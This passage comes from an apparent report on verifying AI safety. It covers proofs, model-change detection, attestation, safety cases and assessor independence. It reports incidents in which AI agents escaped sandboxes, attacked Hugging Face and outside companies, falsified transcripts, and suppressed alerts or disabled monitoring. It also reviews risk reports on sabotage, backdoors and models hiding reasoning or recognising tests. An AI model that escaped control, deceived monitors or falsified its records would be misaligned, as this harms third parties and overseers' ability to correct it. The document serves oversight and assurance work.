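Some researchers nonetheless want to make proof the basis of AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification within that model. They argue that AI systems above some level of capability or risk should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that developers should have to supply the evidence. They think the approach is feasible and that the resulting systems could compete with those that have no guarantees.

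Outsiders could examine the assumptions because they would be written down. A biologist, for example, could inspect the part of the world model about viruses and object to a particular equation without understanding the AI system.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model or specification for the harms that matter most. A model can allow for uncertainty, for instance by including every gust up to a certain speed, and operating limits could keep the drone on the ground in stronger winds. The equivalent is much less clear for a chatbot that advises millions of people or an agent that negotiates with strangers. A world model detailed enough to predict how people react might also be as hard to check as the AI system itself.

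So far the results support the programme only for small, well-understood control problems. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, the networks combine a control policy, the system's dynamics and a safety certificate, and tools must determine whether the certificate is valid for every state within fixed bounds. This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. However, the systems have at most six state variables and the networks at most about 4,000 parameters, and nothing comparable exists for a general-purpose language model.

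### Proofs about the surrounding software

Much more has been proved about the conventional software around a model than about the model itself. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to parts of a computer. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that its code follows its specification. AI may now make such proofs easier to produce. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proving theorems about seL4. A language model's mistakes matter less here than in most other uses, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

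This kind of proof can protect against a model that nobody understands. Suppose an agent can reach the network only through a short program that compares each destination with a list of permitted addresses. Engineers can prove that the program never forwards a message to any other address. Because the model's output is the program's input, the proof covers anything the model writes, including output designed to deceive. A verified program of this kind around AISI's test network would have blocked the attacks on real organisations in July 2026, provided that it was the only way out.

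That condition is a claim about the world, so somebody has to establish that no second connection exists, that the hardware works as the proof assumes, and that the list contains the right addresses. AISI accidentally gave agents in Zero Energy extra access, which is the sort of configuration error that a proof about the gate's code wouldn't catch.

A similar arrangement works for code that a model writes. No program can decide for every possible piece of code whether it is secure, but a company can require the model to supply a proof with its code and reject anything the checker doesn't accept. This will reject some secure code because the model failed to find a proof. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends this use of checkable certificates to systems built around language models. The company still has to specify what the code should do. If the specification for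 a payment program requires correct totals but doesn't mention who may see customers' card numbers, a program that publishes them could pass.

These proofs are most useful for claims about access, such as that an agent can't delete backups or send files outside the company. They are much less useful for claims about what a model tells its users, because harmful and harmless answers reach the user through the same permitted channel.

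## What keeps a verified result valid after release?

Tests and proofs cover a system as it was when assessors examined it. After release, the developer can change it, and customers can use it in ways that nobody examined. Aircraft manufacturers and regulators face the same problem, so they check that each aircraft matches the certified design, limit how crews may fly it, and inspect it for damage throughout its life.

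In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The certified design included four bolts to hold the panel, but the aircraft had left the factory without them, so no test of the design could have protected its passengers. Limits on use are more routine. A flight manual sets a maximum take-off weight, and a crew with too much cargo has to leave some behind. Inspection matters most for old aircraft. In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 that had made nearly 90,000 flights, because the airline's inspections had missed fatigue damage in its skin.

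### Is the company still running the model that assessors tested?

Copies of a model are identical, so if outsiders could examine the files on the company's servers, they could easily check that the deployed model is the one that was verified. They usually see only the model's output, so researchers have looked for ways to identify a model from that.

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to monitor 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to other people's software. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in varying batches. The researchers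 therefore averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests and compared the averages with those from the next 24:

S = the mean, over all tokens, of |average before − average after|.

A change was counted when S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside the providers can tell how many of the 37 mattered, because new chips or serving software can also shift the measurements.

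In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, though one common kind of fine-tuning, which makes much smaller alterations, was harder to detect. Training a backdoor into a model usually alters weights throughout the network, which can shift its reply to "x" even if a tester never finds the password that triggers the backdoor. So it may be much easier to detect that somebody has changed a model than to find out what the change does. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large gateway returned log probabilities.

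A later method needs only the model's text output. At its least random setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model may produce either until a small change to the weights breaks the tie. If the two words are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same word three times in a row on one such prompt, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so on all of five. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider had redirected requests to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

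Both methods compare a service with its own past, so an assessor would have to take the first measurement from the model they tested. With a copy of the weights, an assessor can instead ask whether the service's answers could have come from that model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, examined providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. They score each answer by its surprisal, which is high when the claimed model gives the answer's tokens a low probability:

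z = (observed surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

Honest providers use different settings, such as more or less randomness, which shift the scores of all answers together. After correcting for that shift, the method counts the answers with a z-score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count in 200 answers exceeds a threshold of 5 to 8, depending on the setup.

The method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits at each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider swapped a tenth of its answers for those of a substitute model, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setup. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the chance of detection never exceeded 7%, even with a quarter of the answers swapped. This weakness matters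 for safety verification because an assessor of a frontier model will often worry about a neighbouring checkpoint rather than a rival's product. AISI's two results for Claude Mythos Preview came from such checkpoints.

A provider could also cheat by recognising likely audit questions and sending only those to the genuine model, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They also found that text classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from a compressed version of itself. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many outsiders see only a fixed user interface, so they can't set the randomness or choose what the service records.

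### Chips that sign what they run

Hardware attestation could replace these statistical comparisons if the company cooperates. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the operating system can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a check in which an outsider sends a fresh random number and the chip returns it with the hash, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report.

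An assessor could record a hash of the software during the test and later ask the production server for a signed hash of the software it loaded. If the two match, the server loaded the same software. The hash must also cover the model's weights, or the hashed software must check them. Otherwise the company could load a different model into the same software.

Attestation doesn't slow models down much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Model size was a bigger obstacle, since large models run on several chips at once. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described attestation on graphics processors as limited to one chip, but in August *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a system that covers several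 linked chips.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted the signing keys from Intel and AMD processors using a device between the processor and its memory. With those keys, an attacker can also run AI workloads without the protections on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is much less reassuring for an assessor than for someone who rents a server and worries about hackers, because a developer that runs its own data centre has that access.

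Developers can attest safeguards in the same way. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the method to show that a particular guardrail ran. But a genuine signature doesn't show that the guardrail is effective.

### Changes that can void a result

Even if the weights stay the same, a test result can stop applying when something around the model changes:

- New weights: the developer trains the model further, compresses it to save money, or redirects requests to another model.
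- A new harness: the developer rewrites the standing instructions or changes the serving software. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users, two of which the company blamed on rogue employees. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks, as Chauvin and colleagues recount.
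- New tools: a model that could only answer questions gains a web browser or access to a company's files.
- Changed safeguards: the developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many harmless requests.
- New users: a product for trained staff becomes available to the public, including people who are more vulnerable or more malicious.

Not every change after release requires a complete retest. An assessor can use output monitoring to decide when to investigate, but someone still has to find out what changed and which results it affects. If the developer adds a web browser, for instance, a test of whether the model recites dangerous facts from memory may still be valid, but a test of what it can find out is no longer valid.

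### Operating limits

An assessor can also ask the developer to keep use within the tested conditions, so that the linking assumption holds because the developer enforces it. Permissions restrict which files and tools an agent can use, and network isolation restricts which computers it can reach. Caps on spending and running time can keep the agent within the budget used in the test. With staged access, the developer first releases the system to a small or vetted group and widens access only if no serious problems appear.

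These limits also rely on assumptions. In AISI's tests, no model completed the 32-step corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million tokens per task would keep users in the range where every attempt failed, but only if nobody can save an agent's progress and continue it in a new session or from a second account. Somebody has to test whether this workaround is possible before anyone relies on the cap. In 2026, several companies learned that limits they had assumed would hold did not.

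### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

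Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off environment, but they all used the same internal service to install software. As METR understands it, the makers of that service had not explicitly designed it to keep users apart. The agents' isolation therefore depended on how several systems worked together, and the assumption that they were isolated was false even though each had its own sandbox.

OpenAI also assumed that the agents could solve their tasks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these. Working together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing a single agent would have underestimated what they could do.

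The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries. METR saw only small falsifications, but monitors and investigators both rely on such records, which is a good reason to keep a second log where the agents can't reach it.

Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were after the benchmark's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's account seems somewhat better supported, because METR had the agents' written reasoning. As a preventive measure, keeping answer keys off the internet would remove only the motive that Hugging Face's investigators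 proposed.

METR's investigation had limits too. Three researchers, who took no payment from OpenAI, spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small share of the relevant activity. They did not examine the earlier compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or check whether the company's planned fixes would work.

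### Test environments with an open door

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own records. In a Fortune commentary, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report that Anthropic found a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody noticed at the time.

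The false assumption here was simpler than OpenAI's. Someone could have checked it before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Monitoring outgoing traffic might then have caught a connection that opened later.

Meta also had an incident that summer. ITPro identified the testing company Irregular as the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, one supplier's mistakes affected tests at three competing developers, and an outsider might have mistaken agreement between those tests for independent confirmation. Developers need to verify a contractor's environment as carefully as their own.

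Detecting a problem also doesn't stop it. California's attorney general alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped from its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the state's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically and continued for two more hours. A test of the alarm alone would have given a good result, so the assessor would also have to trigger the alarm on purpose and measure how long the agent keeps running.

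### When should monitoring trigger a new test?

Monitoring lets developers compare a verified harm rate with what happens in use. If assessors have verified a rate below 1 in 10,000 and the product handles 100,000 requests a day, it should average no more than about 10 harmful answers a day. Even at that maximum rate, 20 or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 300, so a daily count of 20 would be a reasonable trigger for a new test.

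The trigger depends on how many harmful answers the monitor catches. If it misses half of them, the true rate could be twice the verified limit while the daily count still looked normal. Developers can estimate the miss rate by planting known harmful answers as a positive control. This works less well if the system can interfere with the monitor. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

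For rare and serious harms, a single incident should be enough to reopen the safety claim. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. They should then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and ask whether the planned countermeasures would address it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Meanwhile, the developer has to decide whether to keep the system running, and the old test result is a poor reason to do so if the incident has refuted one of the test's assumptions.

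### What a failure-free record adds

A record of use contains real inputs, so nobody has to argue that they were representative, at least until the users or their habits change. The record soon becomes strong evidence about common failures.

Evidence from use after release accumulates too slowly to verify claims about rare failures. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day for 90 days without a known failure. By the rule of three, those 9 million tasks put the failure rate below about 1 in 3 million. To show a rate below 1 in 100 million, the company would need 300 million tasks without a known failure, or more than eight years at the same pace.

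A model will probably be replaced long before its operating record can support a strong safety claim. AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and for GPT-6.2 Astra in December. A new model starts without a record, and its predecessor's record helps only if somebody can show that the two behave alike in the relevant respects. A clean record across many models is some evidence that the developer's methods work, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that such a record can't justify much confidence in the next product.

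A failure-free record also contains only the failures that somebody noticed. If monitoring detects a share d of failures, then n uses with no detected failure give an upper bound of about

3 / (n × d).

If the monitor detects only 10% of failures (d = 10%), the upper bound on the failure rate for the 9 million tasks rises from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 300,000. Anthropic's models would have seemed to have clean records in the months before the company reviewed its logs. If a model misbehaves only after disabling the monitor, d is zero and the record gives no bound on how often it misbehaves.

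### How much depends on the developer's word

Outsiders can detect many changes to a served model without the company's help, and researchers have measured how often their methods work. Evidence about incidents and internal monitoring still comes mostly from the developers. OpenAI let METR examine transcripts, but METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report on the attack. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in because it was the victim, but an incident that stays inside a developer's network has no outside victim who could confirm it.

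California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about safety (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure also came from the company, and IBTimes UK cautions that it doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is correct, estimates of the incident rate based on public reports were too low by a factor of about three.

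No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its detailed technical and independent reports. California wants the court to order monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

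Outside assessors could get better evidence under their November agreements with OpenAI. Apollo Research will see behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged and records of how the company intervened, ITPro reports, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors could then check whether the monitors catch planted failures and whether anyone responds in time, instead of relying on OpenAI's count of what it caught.

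## How is evidence combined into one safety conclusion?

An assessor may have capability scores, red-team results, a forecast from replayed conversations and records from monitoring. None of these alone shows that a system is safe enough to release. Developers increasingly combine them in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

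A safety case has one claim at the top, such as "this service will not contribute to a serious attack". The team making the case splits that claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. The team also has to justify the steps that link the evidence to the top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects evidence or sub-claims to the claim they support. For example, a team may correctly measure a 99% refusal rate and still be wrong to conclude that attackers will get no help.

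A defeater is a doubt that would invalidate a claim or a step in a safety case, and a good case lists its own defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a list for a company it calls RobotCorp. One entry is that two claims about what the model can't do rest on the same evaluation method. Some of the doubts remain open, which the paper treats as a sign that the case needs more evidence or argument, not that it will fail. Many of them would invalidate the case if it relied only on the model's inability to do harm, but RobotCorp also relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards.

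### From Piper Alpha to the Nimrod

Where safety cases are required, a company that runs a dangerous operation must explain why it is safe, not just comply with a list of rules. Britain's nuclear industry was an early user of safety cases. They spread to offshore oil after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. Britain's railways adopted a similar system in the 1990s.

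The British armed forces introduced safety cases only in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe.

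The Nimrod aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up its safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was riddled with errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

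Haddon-Cave later told the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* that this work had produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". The flying record was real evidence, but it led people to conclude this before anyone had properly examined the hazards, and having an independent adviser didn't prevent it.

### When three safeguards amount to one

Suppose a company claims that nobody will get help with a serious attack through its chat service. It might split the claim like this:

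| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can't give help that matters | Low scores in tests without safeguards | A better harness or larger budget would raise the scores |
| Safeguards: filters and refusals block attempts to get such help | Red teams failed with every safeguard on | Attackers will use methods the red teams didn't try |
| Monitoring: staff stop anyone who gets through | Monitors caught planted attacks | Attackers will spread their work over many accounts |

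Assume that each sub-claim fails in 1 of every 100 serious attempts, and that an attack succeeds only if all three fail. It is tempting to multiply 1/100 by itself three times and report a risk of 1 in a million. But the correct formula is

P(all three fail) = P(capability fails) × P(safeguards fail, given that capability has failed) × P(monitoring fails, given that both others have failed).

The short calculation works only if the failures are independent, meaning that someone who gets past the filters is no more likely than anyone else to escape the monitors. In practice, someone skilled enough to get past the filters is probably also better at escaping the monitors and at getting useful work out of the model.

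For example, suppose 1 in 100 attempts comes from a skilled attacker, who overcomes each barrier 90% of the time. Everyone else overcomes each barrier once in 1,000 attempts. Averaged over all attempts, each barrier still fails about 1 time in 100, so three teams testing the barriers separately would report the same figures as before. But a skilled attacker overcomes all three with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so about 1 attempt in 137 succeeds. About 73 of every 10,000 attempts would therefore succeed, whereas treating the barriers as independent would give only a 1 in 100 chance of any success in that many attempts.

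A wrong assumption can have the same effect. Perhaps all three teams used the same AI grader to decide which answers are dangerous, and the grader doesn't recognise a new kind of attack. The capability team then underrates the model, and the filters and monitors let the dangerous answers through. Let c be the chance of such a shared fault, and r the chance that a barrier fails for its own reasons when there is no shared fault. Then

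P(all three fail) = c + (1 − c) × r³.

If three barriers each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If instead a shared cause defeats all three once in 1,000 attempts, and each barrier otherwise fails independently 9 times in 1,000, each still fails about 1 time in 100, but all three fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times as often. If the shared cause accounts for every failure, all three fail together 1 time in 100, and the second and third barriers add no protection.

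All three can't fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. An assessor who doesn't know how the failures are related can therefore conclude only that the risk is at most 1 in 100. To justify a lower figure, the assessor could have the same attackers attempt the whole route with filters and monitors running. Showing a rate below 1 in a million this way would take 3 million attempts without a single success, so part of the argument has to come from the design, such as using monitors and graders that share as little as possible with the filters.

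Companies sometimes assume that a safeguard works when it doesn't. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most developed AI documents of this kind, and METR has reviewed them since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage of their own accord and so contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The report covered nine pathways, such as planting back doors in code and poisoning the training data of later models.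 It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and other unpublished evidence. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning might learn to stop writing such reasoning down. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

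In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test or pursue a bad goal without writing anything about it. METR gave little weight to trials in which auditors had found faults planted in models, because those faults were common and easy to trigger. Between drafts, the number of significant issues in the review fell from six to three, partly because Anthropic had addressed them. METR interviewed only one employee and couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

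The next case, for Claude Opus 4.6, covered eight pathways. METR accepted the inference from low risk in each pathway to low total risk. Adding is safer than multiplying here, because the chance that at least one of eight things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. But the estimates can still share a fault. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that three of the eight pathways relied on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests for unintended goals. METR considered the assessment too insensitive to give strong assurance and expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR was also "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

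METR's other major objection concerned the limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself, for which Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 people surveyed believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after a follow-up that METR suspected might have put pressure on them. METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but said in its summary of the review (2026) that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A record like this is weaker evidence against a model that waits for a rare opportunity.

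In May 2026 METR criticized a different part of Anthropic's reporting more harshly. That part argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and it relied on a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic planned revisions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

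Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on that risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a heading in his newsletter *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

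METR had much more evidence for its November reviews, which again covered automated research. It had analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, KSL reports.

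Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

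### Does a safety case expose weak evidence or disguise it?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Supporters expect a written explanation to expose assumptions that outsiders can challenge, and METR's reviews are fairly good evidence that this happens. METR's questions about training pressure led Anthropic to correct an answer that would otherwise have supported the safety conclusion. After METR objected that the Opus 4.6 report was unclear about which abilities sabotage would require, Anthropic revised the report and METR withdrew its objection.

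Critics fear that a long, orderly document makes weak evidence look convincing, which Risktec, following the Nimrod Review, calls "paper safety". The Nimrod case is the clearest engineering example, and the May 2026 review describes a milder case in AI. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but a reader without METR's other evidence would have had only weak reasons to believe it. Anthropic also told METR privately about flaws, not visible in the report, in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a hidden task unnoticed. The flaws meant that the model was probably less capable than reported, but they also made METR slightly more likely to suspect errors in the other experiments.

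METR endorsed the low-risk conclusion in all five reviews. The models may have been low-risk, but nobody has measured how often reviewers would endorse an unsound case. If reviewers endorse 95% of sound cases and 60% of unsound ones, an endorsement multiplies the odds that a case is unsound by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which is weak evidence that the case is sound. If they endorse only 5% of unsound cases, it multiplies those odds by about 0.05. Companies could estimate how often reviewers endorse unsound cases by giving them some cases with serious errors planted in them. METR has recommended similar tests of Anthropic's internal checks, including deliberate attempts to defeat its monitoring and code reviews.

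Risktec reports that Haddon-Cave's review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that are succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, so it is hardly succinct. It does better on "home-grown", since Anthropic's own staff know the systems they describe, whereas the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod safety case. But those staff also work for the company that wants to release the model. METR suggests that Anthropic state which evidence is critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion. This would help reviewers find the crucial evidence in a long report, and make it harder for the company to keep its conclusion if that evidence failed.

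## Who may verify, what must they see, and what do the rules require?

METR could correct Anthropic's safety cases only because Anthropic showed it unpublished evidence and answered its questions. Anthropic could have refused, and it had a say in which evidence METR could publish. Assessors in this position may still do honest work, but readers need to know how much the company controlled what the assessors saw and published.

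### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems, software and hardware, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts.

Assessors are technically independent if they took no part in building the system and work out for themselves what it should do and how it might fail. They use their own tools where they can, and test any they share with the developer. An assessor who follows the developer's guide to setting up a harness is slightly less independent.

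Assessors are managerially independent if an organisation separate from the developer decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. They are financially independent if the developer doesn't control their budget, and so can't end an awkward investigation by cutting their funding.

An assessor can easily have one of these kinds of independence without the others. A university researcher with a government grant is financially independent of an AI company, but loses much of their managerial independence if the company chooses which models and documents they may open. A firm could meet the EU chapter's definition of an independent external assessor and still run only tests that the developer designed.

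The standard also describes assessors who work alongside the developers and give them quick feedback. These assessors keep managerial and financial independence but lose some technical independence, because they start to see the system as its builders do. This is the main risk of placing outside assessors inside an AI company, even if the company keeps its promises to them.

### The Brumadinho dam

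On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared the dam stable.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had divided the strength of the dam's material by the stress on it, for the case in which the waste loses strength too quickly for water to drain away. The result was 1.09, so the dam was only about 9% stronger than it had to be. Experts whom Vale had consulted recommended a factor of at least 1.3, but the engineers accepted a minimum of 1.05, so the dam passed.

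According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had turned to TÜV SÜD after another consultancy, Tractebel, declined to certify the dam. A TÜV SÜD engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether the firm would sign, and that he took the question as pressure because the firm could lose the contract.

A company that can replace its assessor can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose each of several competent firms has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe dam, and their mistakes are independent. If the owner asks one firm, the unsafe dam passes 20% of the time. If the owner keeps asking until somebody approves, the chance that it passes within k attempts is

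1 − 0.8ᵏ,

which is 49% after three firms and 67% after five. Someone who saw only the final certificate would think the chance was still 20%. A rule that made the owner disclose every firm it had approached would remove most of this problem.

The courts have been slow to settle who was responsible. State prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide in January 2020. After a dispute over jurisdiction, a federal court accepted charges against those people and both companies in January 2023. Victims' families have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, but the company denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

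### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The assessor at Brumadinho at least worked for a different company, whereas Boeing's own staff did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

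The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The US House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. The committee also described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences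 of reporting it.

These employees had the access that outside AI assessors usually ask for. They worked in the building, knew the engineers and could read the documents, but they lacked managerial and financial independence. More access would probably not have helped, because no one passed the information on.

Delegation also makes it hard for a regulator to tell when something has been left out, if it sees only the company's summaries. An AI regulator that relies on a developer's risk report has the same problem unless it can demand the underlying records.

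### How much an assessor takes on trust

Outsiders who read that somebody has audited an AI company can't tell from this how much the auditor was able to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the assessor examines | What the assessor must still trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
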